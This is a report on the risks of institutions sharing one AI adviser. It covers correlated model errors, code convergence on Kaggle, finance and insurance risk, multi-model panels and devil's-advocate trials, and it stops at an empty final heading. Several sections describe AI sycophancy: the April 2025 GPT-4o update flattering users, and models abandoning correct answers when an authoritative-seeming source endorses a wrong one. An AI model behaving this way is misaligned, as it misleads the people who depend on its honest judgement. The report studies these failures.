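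A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points, far more than the ten best bots did. Correlated errors could explain why the extra bots did not help, but many of them may simply have been poor forecasters.

### Contest code that looks more alike

Kaggle, a site where people compete to solve the same data problem with code, gives a clearer view of AI habits entering people's finished work. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, examined 61,565 public submissions to 285 contests between 2019 and mid-2026.

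Programs that use random numbers often start from a "seed", a number that lets someone else reproduce the results. Programmers usually don't care which number they choose, and many pick 42 as a joke from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Among submissions that set a seed, the share using 42 rose by about 0.3 percentage points a month before ChatGPT and about 1.2 points a month afterwards, reaching 92% by May 2026. Submissions with comments that looked AI-written were more likely to use 42, even when Burtch compared work by the same person and within the same contest.

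A shared seed shows that people accept a model's defaults, but not that they think alike. Burtch therefore measured similarity in two ways. One measure counted the words and symbols in the code, and the other used embeddings to capture what the code is meant to do. In a check with artificial examples, the first grouped programs that used the same names for things, while the second grouped programs that used the same method.

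| | Wording of the code | Approach to the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between two submissions at ChatGPT's launch | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Change in its monthly trend afterwards | −0.0017 | −0.0007, not significant |
| Number of independent ways in which submissions varied at launch | 33.5 | 25.2 |
| Change in its monthly trend afterwards | −0.160 | +0.044, not significant |

Submissions became more alike in wording on both measures. Average distance doesn't settle whether they also became more alike in approach, since the margin of error includes a decline as fast as the one in wording. The count of independent ways in which submissions varied gives clearer evidence. On that measure, variety in wording fell over three and a half years by about 20% of its original level, relative to the earlier trend, while the largest decline in approach within the margin of error is about 3%.

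Code by people who had competed before ChatGPT also became more alike in wording but not in approach, so newcomers who let AI write everything don't explain the change. But in contests with more AI-written submissions, approaches were slightly more alike, an effect about half as large as the one on wording. So AI may have narrowed people's approaches a little.

Burtch suggests that people's work becomes more alike only in the choices they leave to the model. For example, someone may tell an assistant which method to use but let it name the variables. This fits the finding that names, data loading and plotting became more alike while the choice of machine-learning method did not. It also fits the experiment on metaphors, in which people's ideas stayed about as varied as before when the AI only helped explain them.

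The same reasoning is less reassuring for a policy committee. The members of the invented health inspectorate asked the assistant whether the plan was sound, which left the main judgement to the model. Burtch expects approaches to converge more when people think the model knows better than they do. Kaggle also rewards competitors for finding something their rivals missed and quickly shows them how well it worked. Someone who finds a flaw in a director's plan may wait years for evidence and may get no reward for being right.

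### Government departments

In *Rewiring the state* (2026), the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee warned that the British public sector depends on a small number of large technology suppliers, such as Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, and that ministers seem too comfortable with this. The MPs were worried about being unable to switch supplier and about foreign adversaries exploiting the dependence, not about officials all getting the same advice.

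Counting suppliers is a poor way to find out whether officials consult the same AI model, because departments can run different models on computers rented from one firm or buy rival products that contain the same model. Officials who do share a model may use it only for tasks like tidying up minutes or finding a regulation, where it has little chance to influence their judgement.

To establish that a shared assistant had shaped a policy, an investigator would need to know what officials thought before they consulted it, what they asked, what answers they got and which documents those answers were based on. Ordinary records contain almost none of this. The minutes of the inspectorate's meeting would show a short discussion and a unanimous vote, but not the six consultations on Monday. Well-documented government examples are therefore hard to find, but their scarcity is only weak evidence that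 shared assistants have had no effect.

The MPs' complaint about hype is closer to Janis's concerns. They say that optimistic official claims, including a supposed £45 billion a year in productivity savings from digitisation, demoralise civil servants and encourage the belief that the government rewards over-optimism more than honesty. This resembles a leader stating a preference early, which is one of the better-supported parts of groupthink theory.

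An assistant could spread such optimism further. If a strategy document in the shared context includes the £45 billion figure, the assistant may repeat it to any official who asks what a digital project could save. In experiments by Kumar and Chopra, models often gave up correct answers when a "verified source" endorsed a wrong one, which suggests that an official document could strongly influence the assistant's answers.

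### Investment and insurance

Financial firms shared models long before chat assistants existed. Haldane and May described in 2011 how, when many institutions use the same model of risk, their investments can look diversified until they all fail together. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites this as a precedent for shared AI. Each firm may have followed a sensible procedure, and only someone who can see all the firms' positions can see the danger.

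In November 2026 Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published a report called *The AI Resilience Challenge*. The University of St. Gallen's *AI Resilience* (2026), its announcement of the report, warns that failures could spread across many businesses and entire industries because apparently independent AI systems can have the same weaknesses. According to Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026), the report separates two dangers:

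- Concentration risk comes from depending on the same supplier, model or cloud service. If it stops working, everyone who relies on it stops too.
- Correlation risk comes from systems that all keep running but make similar bad decisions, perhaps because they learned from similar data.

An institution would notice an outage at once, but it could act on correlated bad advice for months. Buying from several suppliers gives some protection against outages, though less if the suppliers all rent the same computers, and it may give none against correlated advice.

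The report's warning is based on 50 interviews between July and September 2026, and 36 of the people interviewed were executives at the insurer Zurich. The report doesn't estimate how often shared failures happen or what they cost.

Zurich has a reason to care, because insurance depends on customers not all making claims at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms against losses from AI errors, and each firm has a 1% chance of claiming £1 million in a given year. The insurer expects to pay £10 million. If the claims are independent, the total will typically differ from that by about £3 million. If they have a correlation of 0.1, the typical difference is about £32 million. The average cost is the same, but the insurer needs far more money in reserve for a bad year if claims are correlated.

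The evidence that AI models give similar investment advice is stronger than the evidence that anyone trades on it. Chen, Green and colleagues found that GPT-4o's forecasts of the American market had correlations of about 0.7 with those of two rival models. To show an effect on investors, a researcher would have to find that funds using the same assistant trade more alike than they used to, and more alike than funds using different assistants. The researcher would also have to allow for shared news, as Spiro allowed for the outcomes of forecasts. Two funds may buy the same share because the company has just announced record profits, rather than because their assistants recommended it.

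Business Quarter also describes the report's concern about AI agents that can act without a person approving each step. For an investment committee, this could remove the last safeguard against a shared mistake, which is the chance for a sceptical colleague to read an assistant's memo and object before the money moves. If an agent can place the order itself, that colleague may not learn of the mistake until the loss appears.

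### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o is the clearest example of one change altering every user's adviser at once. The company began releasing it on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* notes that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week and that a single default personality could not suit them all.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company approved the update. The people who made the decision had four kinds of evidence, or would have had four if one had not been missing:

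1. Automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good.
2. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version.
3. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody had specifically asked them to look for sycophancy.
4. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

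OpenAI released an update that had good results, even though a few testers had unfavorable impressions of it, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

The favourable results were less independent than they looked, because OpenAI judged the trial partly by the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had probably helped make the model more flattering. The flattery could therefore have raised the model's score. The testers' impressions did not depend on those ratings, so they could reveal a fault the ratings had helped cause. OpenAI lost much of the benefit of having testers when it gave their impressions less weight because they conflicted with the numbers.

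The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. The company also saw the model's stored memory of users make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

It is doubtful that this was groupthink. OpenAI's account does not mention anyone putting pressure on the testers, and their doubts did reach the people who decided, as the engineers' doubts did before the Challenger launch. The account also does not mention staff asking GPT-4o whether to release the update. The company's own short public account might leave such things out, but on the available evidence, the people who decided failed because they gave several related numbers more weight than the testers' independent judgement.

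The speed of the change matters more for institutions that use these assistants. A department that had tested ChatGPT in March would have been consulting a noticeably different model by the last weekend of April. OpenAI did not announce the change in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes had said too little. Human advisers' judgment also varies, but a department's whole staff would seldom become more flattering at the same time.

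Sharing one model also made the repair unusually fast. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. No employer could correct the habits of several hundred human advisers in that time. But restoring the model did not undo decisions people had already made with its encouragement. An institution could limit this danger by staying on a fixed version of a model until it had tested the next one, and by recording which version its staff consulted on important decisions.

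OpenAI has said that it will now treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is only testers' impressions and the metrics look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and an optional early trial for users willing to give direct feedback. The new tests help catch sycophancy, but taking testers' impressions seriously may matter more for catching the next fault, since probably nobody will have written a test for it.

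### Choosing between safety research proposals

An AI laboratory that consults its own model about safety research has a particularly close version of the problem. All its researchers may share one adviser, and that adviser may have some of the faults they are trying to study. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether models can tell good research proposals from weaker ones. They built the test in three stages:

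1. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals in response to research questions. Many of the questions came from working backwards from 93 proposals that people had presented in Anthropic's fellowship programme.
2. Four safety researchers scored the proposals for each question from 1 to 5. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.
3. The team kept comparisons in which the researchers were strongly confident and the two scores differed by at least two points. This left 92 pairs of proposals.

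The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time. Random guessing would score 50%, and Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would score 77%. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, and almost all the models scored within the range that chance could easily produce. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

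Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. If those 74 are part of the full set, the model was right on about 51 of them and on only about 4 of the remaining 18, where both proposals answered the same question. Eighteen pairs is a very small sample, and some proposals appear in several pairs. But a team deciding how to tackle a particular problem has to choose between proposals that answer the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, in such comparisons, models give too much weight to how closely a proposal answers the question, and so perhaps too little to whether the research would work.

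A laboratory could lose a lot by letting its researchers copy such a model. If three researchers each agreed with the preferred answer 77% of the time and made their mistakes independently, their majority would agree with it 87% of the time. If all three copied Fable 5, the figure would be 60%. Real colleagues' mistakes are less independent, so the loss would be smaller.

The preferred answers are the researchers' opinions. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which produced better research, so a model that disagreed with the researchers could occasionally have been right. If some ideas are fashionable among safety researchers, models score higher by favouring them. One AI model wrote all the proposals, so the test doesn't show how a model would compare one of them with an odd but promising idea from a person, which is where a shared adviser might do the most damage.

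The researchers' own discussions are more encouraging. Before talking, they agreed with one another only 53% of the time. After discussion, the figure was 68%, counting only judgements made with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues measured each pair's agreement with another pair that had talked separately, so one person giving way to their partner would not by itself have raised the figure. The transcripts suggest a more useful process, in which people sometimes found that one of them had misread the proposal.

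AI systems do much better at safety research when they can measure success directly. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents devise training methods against ten known faults in models, and the strongest methods significantly reduced the faults. Public tests for faults such as deception and sycophancy already existed, so the agents could check whether a method had worked. OpenAI's release process in April 2025 had no test for sycophancy. Agents like these could have helped the company lower a sycophancy score, but only after someone had decided that sycophancy was worth measuring.

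## Trials of consulting several AI models instead of one

An institution that consults several AI models might catch some of the mistakes its staff would all share if they relied on one. Whether it does depends more on how much the models' mistakes differ, and on what people do when the answers conflict, than on the number of models.

### Four versions of the proposal

The simplest approach is to put the same question to models from different companies and compare the answers. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post on Microsoft's Copilot blog, describes a feature called Council that gives one question to an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model at the same time. Each writes a complete report, and a judge model then summarises where the reports agree and differ and what each adds. *The Star Chamber*, a post from Mozilla.ai, describes a similar tool for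 reviewing code.

A related Microsoft feature, Critique, has one model write a draft and a second model review and improve it. On 100 research tasks, it scored 3.3 points higher than Microsoft's single-model version for breadth and depth of analysis, and 2.6 points higher for factual accuracy. But a second pass by the same model might also have improved the draft, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from using a different model.

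An institution could instead give different models to different departments or committee members. If all six members of the invented health inspectorate's committee read the same Council report, they still share one source, though perhaps a better one. If three members use one model and three use another, they may arrive with different objections, which they then have to raise in the meeting. If only one model identifies the problem with the complaints figure, and each of the three members who read its answer has a 30% chance of mentioning it, the problem will come up in 66% of meetings.

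The simplest version has one model play several roles. Duke University's *Using an AI Council to Improve Reasoning Verification and Decision Making* (2026) suggests roles such as a sceptic, an implementation lead, a citation checker and a synthesiser that writes the final answer. This needs only one supplier, but every role draws on the same model.

### What a dissimilar adviser adds

Suppose an institution averages several estimates of a project's cost, and each estimate is typically off by £10 million. The table assumes that any two models' errors have a correlation of 0.391, the figure *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measured on one of its tests.

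| Advisers | Effective number of advisers | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 1 | £10.0 million |
| Three models | 1.7 | £7.7 million |
| Four models | 1.8 | £7.4 million |
| Nine models | 2.2 | £6.8 million |
| Three models and one adviser with unrelated errors | 2.5 | £6.3 million |

The last row applies the same formula to three models and one outsider. These four advisers form six pairs. The three pairs of models each have a correlation of 0.391, and the three pairs that include the outsider have a correlation of 0, so the average is about 0.196. The effective number of independent advisers is then 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.196), or 2.5. Adding one outsider to three models therefore helps more than adding six similar models. An unlimited number of similar models would be worth only 2.6 independent advisers.

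The calculation assumes that the outsider is as accurate as the models. If the outsider's typical error is twice as large as theirs, a plain average of all four is worth 1.7 advisers, slightly less than four similar models. The outsider can still help if it counts for less. With a weight of about 13%, the panel is worth 1.9 advisers.

In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) combined doctors' diagnoses of 2,133 written cases with those of five models from different companies. Each doctor or model could rank up to five possible diagnoses, and the researchers gave more weight to higher-ranked diagnoses and to more accurate doctors and models. The five models together did better than 85% of the doctors, but adding even one doctor improved the result.

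The doctors helped because they made different mistakes than the models. When a model left the correct diagnosis off its list, an individual doctor included it 30% to 38% of the time, depending on the model. A group of doctors, in turn, gained more from adding one of the two best models than from adding another doctor.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and doctors would probably find fewer errors to correct in newer ones. Zöller and colleagues also set the weights using cases with known answers, which a policy committee seldom has. And the doctors hadn't seen the models' answers, whereas an institution's outside expert may already have read the assistant's memo.

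### People with one, three or five AI advisers

A panel may contain useful information that its users fail to extract. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested this with 348 online workers in Asia, 260 of whom took part in the main study. Each participant predicted 50 outcomes of one kind: whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet a partner again. Each prediction had three steps:

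1. The participant made a prediction and rated their confidence.
2. They read the predictions of one, three or five AI advisers, one after another, each with a short explanation.
3. They made a final prediction and rated their confidence again.

The advisers were decision trees, simple programs that sort cases by applying a series of tests. GPT-4o turned the steps behind each tree's answer into ordinary prose. Every tree was right in exactly 70% of cases, but the trees were wrong in different cases. Participants were right 64% of the time before they saw any advice.

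People were more accurate with three advisers than with one on two of the three tasks. On the income task, people with three advisers were right 73.7% of the time on average, compared with 70.6% for people with one. On the dating task, the medians were 68% and 64%. The number of advisers made no significant difference to accuracy on the reoffending task, and five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task. These results are weaker evidence against large panels than the paper's title suggests, because each condition had only about 30 people and the advantage of five advisers over one on the dating task came close to significance.

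Agreement among the advisers had a much clearer effect. The table shows how often participants who initially disagreed with the panel's majority switched to its answer.

| Panel | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three advisers, unanimous | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| Three advisers, split 2–1 | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| Five advisers, unanimous | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| Five advisers, split 4–1 | 74% | 38% | 42% |
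| Five advisers, split 3–2 | 30% | 21% | 28% |

One dissenting adviser helped people resist a wrong majority. On income questions, people who started with the right answer kept it 21% of the time when all three advisers were wrong, but 60% of the time when one adviser agreed with them. Dissent also made people less likely to accept a correction. When they started with the wrong answer and the majority was right, they switched 90% of the time if the panel was unanimous and 46% of the time if it was split.

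In cases where people had disagreed with the majority of advisers, they ended up right slightly less often with a split panel than with a unanimous one, on all three tasks. However, the researchers did not randomise dissent, and advisers presumably split more often on harder cases, which would bias the comparison against split panels.

With five advisers, participants' accuracy improved on every task after a 4–1 split but did not improve significantly on any task after a 3–2 split. Confidence fell after 3–2 splits on the income and reoffending tasks. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion and information overload, and some participants said that disagreement confused them.

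Some of that hesitation was reasonable, though. If five advisers err independently and each is right 70% of the time, opposing votes cancel out, so a 3–2 majority is only as reliable as one adviser. A 4–1 majority has a net lead of three votes, which makes it right about 93% of the time:

0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³) = 0.93

The trees had all learned from the same 500 cases, so their real majorities were probably less reliable than this. A participant lost little by ignoring a 3–2 split.

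People did not seem to follow the panels out of a wish to please them. With three or five advisers, they rated the pressure they felt at 1.1 to 1.6 on a scale of 0 to 6. When Tsuchiya and Baba gave 88 new participants advisers with faces, names and a conversational style, neither accuracy nor reliance changed significantly.

The decision trees had no access to the participant's opinion, so they could not adjust their advice to match it. A panel of chat assistants might all agree only because each was given the director's briefing note, and the experiment suggests that people would find their agreement very persuasive.

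### Why good panels look divided

Users may take a split among the advisers as a sign that the panel has failed. Sasahara and colleagues calculated how often splits would occur in an ideal panel, whose advisers are independent and equally accurate. They counted a split only if at least two advisers were on each side. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right on more than 99.999% of questions, but the panel splits on about 61% of them.

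As an ideal panel grows, a correct majority and a visible split both become almost certain, at rates that depend on p, the chance that each adviser is right. In a large panel, each extra adviser multiplies the chance of a wrong majority by about 2√(p(1 − p)) and the chance of near-unanimity by about p. These factors are equal when p is 0.8. When p is lower, near-unanimity becomes rare faster than wrong majorities do, so a visible split eventually becomes more likely than a correct majority. This happens with 6 advisers who are each right 60% of the time, 14 who are right 70%, or 32 who are right 75%.

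These numbers are a reason to tell staff in advance how much disagreement to expect, because they may otherwise stop trusting a panel that is working well. They are not limits on how many advisers to consult, since a split panel can still have a correct majority. Sasahara and colleagues also recommend keeping a minority answer visible if it identifies a serious risk, even when the system presents a single combined answer. In the inspectorate's case, the minority answer could be the one report that explains why complaints fell.

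Real models share many mistakes, so they will often disagree less than a panel of models with independent errors would. The calculation also applies only to questions with a right answer. Models might disagree about whether the savings justify fewer visits because they weigh the tradeoff differently, and counting votes wouldn't settle that.

When models disagree, users may be poor at telling which one to believe. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who found out the correct answers learned to rely more on helpful models than unhelpful ones. Without that feedback, participants did not significantly adjust their reliance to how reliable a model was. An institution that learns years later whether a policy worked gives its staff almost no such feedback.

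### One model playing several roles

Assigning roles to a model widens the range of opinions it produces. *More Is Not More* (2026) found this in all seven models tested, and most of the benefit usually came from a one-sentence description of a person's occupation. Adding more roles broadened the range more than describing each role in greater detail. Assigning a sceptic's role could therefore be an easy way to find objections that an ordinary answer omits.

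An institution shouldn't count agreement between roles played by one model as confirmation. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, had GPT-5.5 Chat play a sceptic, an advocate and a domain expert. Each role read the same evidence, judged whether it supported a claim, and judged again after seeing the others' arguments. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.52 to 0.86. At those levels, three roles are worth only 1.1 to 1.5 independent advisers, compared with 1.7 for the three models in the cost example.

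The second round mostly repeated material from the first. When a role expressed at least 90% confidence in a judgement, it was right only about 58% of the time. Ji also tried rewriting the roles' instructions, but every version failed on the same 49 of 120 test questions. The panel's accuracy was 8.5 percentage points higher than a single adviser's on one set of questions and 4.4 points lower on another. The single adviser used a smaller model than the panel, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of debate.

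An institution might go further and use AI to rehearse a whole meeting. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, tested how realistic such a rehearsal would be. Shao replayed 100 discussions in which people had worked on a logic puzzle, choosing which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Each person was replaced by an AI agent that started with the answer the person had given before the discussion. All the agents used the same DeepSeek model.

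Of the 45 human groups in which every person spoke, 51% ended in full agreement. Simulated versions of these groups did so 85% of the time when the model answered directly and 96% when it reasoned first. The agents often dropped the views Shao had assigned them. With reasoning, only 17% of their final answers matched their initial ones.

Some of this agreement did not come from discussion. When Shao hid the agents' messages from one another, 91% of the reasoning groups still agreed unanimously. Most of those groups probably agreed because the model could solve the original puzzle. But when Shao replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with neutral words, 99% of the reasoning groups agreed, and 74% of all the groups agreed on a wrong answer.

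This is one puzzle, and simulated groups did better on a different test. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to simulate the members of groups making foreign-policy decisions. In five of six comparisons, changing the scenario shifted the simulated groups in the same direction as the human groups. So a simulation might help an institution predict whether a new argument will make a committee more cautious, but it could badly underestimate how many members will still object at the end.

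### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Software engineers faced a similar problem decades ago. To make critical systems more reliable, some proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and the system chooses an output by vote. The method's promised reliability depended on the versions failing independently.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decided whether radar signals justified launching a missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each version had to pass 200 test cases before the researchers ran all 27 on a million more.

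Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. Shared failures often involved programs from both universities, so recruiting from a second university had not removed them.

The students had made some of the same mistakes in reasoning. For example, the programs had to check whether three points lay on a straight line. One way is to measure the angle they form, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they are in line. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, which is also one explanation for AI models' shared errors.

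Voting could still have made failures much rarer. By the paper's published counts, an average program failed on about 702 of the million cases, while at least two programs in a random set of three would have failed together on about 37. If failures had been independent, that number would have been about one, so an engineer who assumed independence would have greatly overestimated the safety of voting. Language models are wrong much more often than these programs were, at least on hard questions, so a wrong majority is a far more common danger.

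### Costs and the temptation to choose

Consulting more models takes more money and time. Ji's panel called the model six times for each question, and Microsoft's Council produces two full reports plus a summary, which staff then have to read. If busy staff read only the summary, they are all relying on a single model again, the judge, and may all miss anything it leaves out.

An institution can save money by reserving panels for consequential or disputed questions. In one trial, Ji called on the full panel only when it seemed likely to help. This cut the text the model had to process by 24% to 45% with no detectable loss of accuracy, though the trial had only 50 questions from each collection.

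Adding a supplier can create a security problem for confidential work, because the supplier may have to handle the institution's documents. According to Microsoft's help page, an administrator must allow access to Anthropic's models before staff can use them in Researcher. A department that handles secrets may reasonably refuse. It could run a second model on its own computers, but if that model were weaker, it would need less weight in any combined answer.

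The most serious cost may be that a panel makes it easier to find support for a bad plan. Microsoft tells Council's users that they can compare the reports and "choose the output", or combine them. Suppose each of three models has an independent 30% chance of endorsing a bad plan:

| How the institution uses the models | Chance that the bad plan gets support |
|---|---|
| Consults one model | 30% |
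| Requires at least two of three to agree | 22% |
| Lets the plan's advocate choose among three answers | 66% |

If the models' errors are correlated, both of the panel figures move closer to 30%, so the majority rule helps less and choosing one report does less harm. Even an honest advocate who believes in a plan may find the favourable report the most convincing of the three. An institution can reduce this risk by deciding how to combine the answers before anyone sees them, and by giving the committee every report.

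## Trials of assigned dissent and of changes in how groups consult AI

An institution can also change how its staff disagree and when they consult the assistant, whether it buys one model or several. Assigning someone to object seems to help less than most advice on groupthink suggests. In one trial, having an AI pass on junior members' objections made those members feel worse. An AI that managed the discussion without having the right answer was more useful.

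### Janis's own remedies

Rose lists Janis's nine recommendations, which include bringing in outsiders and setting up parallel groups. Janis also wanted leaders to invite criticism and keep their own preference to themselves at first. He recommended having at least one devil's advocate at every meeting, and holding a "second chance" meeting where members could reconsider before announcing a decision.

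The advice to leaders has the best support, since groups in Flowers's and Leana's experiments discussed more options when the leader held back. But the effect is inconsistent. In a 2001 experiment by Ahlfinger and Esser, a leader who promoted a favourite option significantly affected only 4 of 15 signs of groupthink and poor decision-making, and Callaway found in 1985 that dominant members improved a group's decisions.

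A leader's silence may also achieve little if staff can guess what the leader wants. Esser describes 't Hart's 1990 study of the Iran–Contra affair, in which American officials secretly sold arms to Iran and used the money to fund rebels in Nicaragua. 't Hart argued that strong ties to a leader produce "anticipatory compliance", in which people comply before anyone asks them to.

The evidence for outside experts is less direct. Isolation predicted groupthink in McCauley's historical cases, and Moorhead and Montanari found that isolated groups made worse decisions in the laboratory. But neither result shows that a visiting expert would have prevented the mistakes. None of the 15 experiments in Rose's tables tested a second-chance meeting, and Rose recommended that researchers test Janis's remedies more.

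### Assigned and sincere dissent

The devil's advocate began as a Catholic Church official who, from 1587, argued against each candidate for sainthood. Charles Schwenk pooled experiments on the technique in a 1990 meta-analysis. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), he found that individuals exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than those who were not. Valacich and Schwenk's *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* reports that earlier research also found benefits for groups, compared with relying on unchallenged expert advice.

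*Creating contrarian teams*, a book extract in Business Standard, describes the evidence on small groups as mixed and concludes that someone assigned to dissent helps a group far less than a genuine dissenter does. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth ran the main experiments behind this view and describes them in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

In the first, people sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should receive. All the participants favoured a low sum. The messages they saw from the others were scripted, and in some groups one scripted member argued for a high sum, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were identical, but participants who faced the sincere dissenter then listed thoughts on both sides of the case,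 while those who faced the devil's advocate mostly listed more reasons for their original view.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested whether people discount a devil's advocate because they doubt that she means what she says. It compared a sincere dissenter with three advocates: one whose real opinion nobody knew, one known to disagree with her assigned case, and one known to believe it. The groups discussed a management problem, and members then listed as many solutions as they could. Sincere dissent led to more and better solutions. The three advocates did equally poorly, so being asked to object seems to have cancelled the benefit of dissent, even when the advocate was known to believe her case.

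These results are compatible with Schwenk's, because a devil's advocate can be better than no challenge and still be worse than a real opponent. Nemeth also measured how people thought and how many ideas they had, but not whether they reached the right answer, which is what an inspectorate or an investment committee would most like to know.

### An AI that objects

In 2024, Chiang and colleagues built an early AI devil's advocate for groups already using AI to help them decide. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* to help a junior who disagrees with senior colleagues. They put 96 Koreans into 24 groups, each with three seniors and one junior. The instructions steered the seniors towards a safe option and the junior towards a bold one. The seniors also decided whether the junior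 deserved a bonus.

Each group made two decisions by text chat, one about promoting a team leader and one about choosing a contractor. It had no AI for one of them. For the other, GPT-4o joined the chat in one of two ways:

- It posted a gentle objection to the majority's view every eight turns.
- It posted objections in the same way, but the junior could also send it private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors did not know about this channel.

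The table shows the juniors' average ratings on scales from 1 to 7.

| | No AI | AI objections | AI objections and relayed messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfied with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

Lee and colleagues expected the relay to protect juniors, but juniors watched their colleagues ignore arguments they had sent privately through the AI. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one senior said. Juniors with the relay typed more, about 709 characters compared with 578 without AI, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They also had to follow the discussion while writing private messages and waiting for the AI's next turn.

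The AI's own objections made juniors more satisfied but probably did not give them more influence over decisions. Across the trial, groups chose what the seniors preferred about 80% of the time. Only about a dozen juniors tried each version of the AI. The tasks had no right answer, so the trial could not show whether the seniors were wrong to ignore the AI.

Nemeth's second experiment suggests that it may hardly matter whether a model told to object believes its objections or is only role-playing, since people discounted even an advocate who believed her case. The relay may have led the seniors to discount a real colleague in the same way. Some of the AI's posts were a junior's sincere objections, but the seniors could not tell them from the routine ones.

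Discounting an assigned objector is also partly rational. An adviser with orders to object will object to good plans and bad ones alike, so the fact that it objects is no evidence either way. Suppose instead that a model is free to agree, and objects to 60% of bad plans and 20% of good ones. A member of the invented inspectorate's committee who is 70% sure that the video plan is sound should fall to 44% on hearing that this model objects:

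(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.44

If the model was instructed to object, the member should stay at 70% unless the objection contains a good argument or a new fact. The objection might, for example, raise the question of who used to record the complaints, which a member could then check. So an assigned AI objector is best used to find things to check, and its disagreement shouldn't count as a vote.

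### Debates between two models

Assigned arguments seem to help people when they hear both sides. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue opposite sides of obscure questions about science and technology. One question was whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or only supported exploratory research. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. The copies did not know what readers believed, so they could not flatter them.

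Readers chose between the two answers before and after the debate. About half of them started with a false belief about the general topic. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one assigned answer and the person could question it, accuracy went from 51% to 49%. That model defended the wrong answer about half the time, as an office assistant might if it always took the director's side.

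The improvement from 41% to 57.6% is less impressive than it sounds, because readers who lost faith in their first answer and guessed would have reached 50%. Judging by the percentages, only about 92 people took part in this condition, too few for 57.6% to be clearly better than guessing. However, in a separate experiment with group discussion, 63% of people were right after reading the debate, which is hard to attribute to chance.

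The discussion that followed added nothing, and accuracy ended at 62%. Combining people's separate answers by vote worked better. In a reanalysis of the same data, votes weighted by confidence were right 46% of the time before the debates and 65% afterwards. Discussion probably helped little because the members, unlike the former inspector on the invented committee, had no private facts to pool.

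An institution would be unwise to let another AI judge the debate. Debates made some models more accurate and others less accurate. Carro and colleagues formed panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, gave some of the copies false beliefs, and had each panel reach a consensus. The panels' accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. In discussions among copies, those that started with true beliefs but were in the minority gave up the right answer more often than those with false beliefs adopted it. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern.

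### A facilitator that does not know the answer

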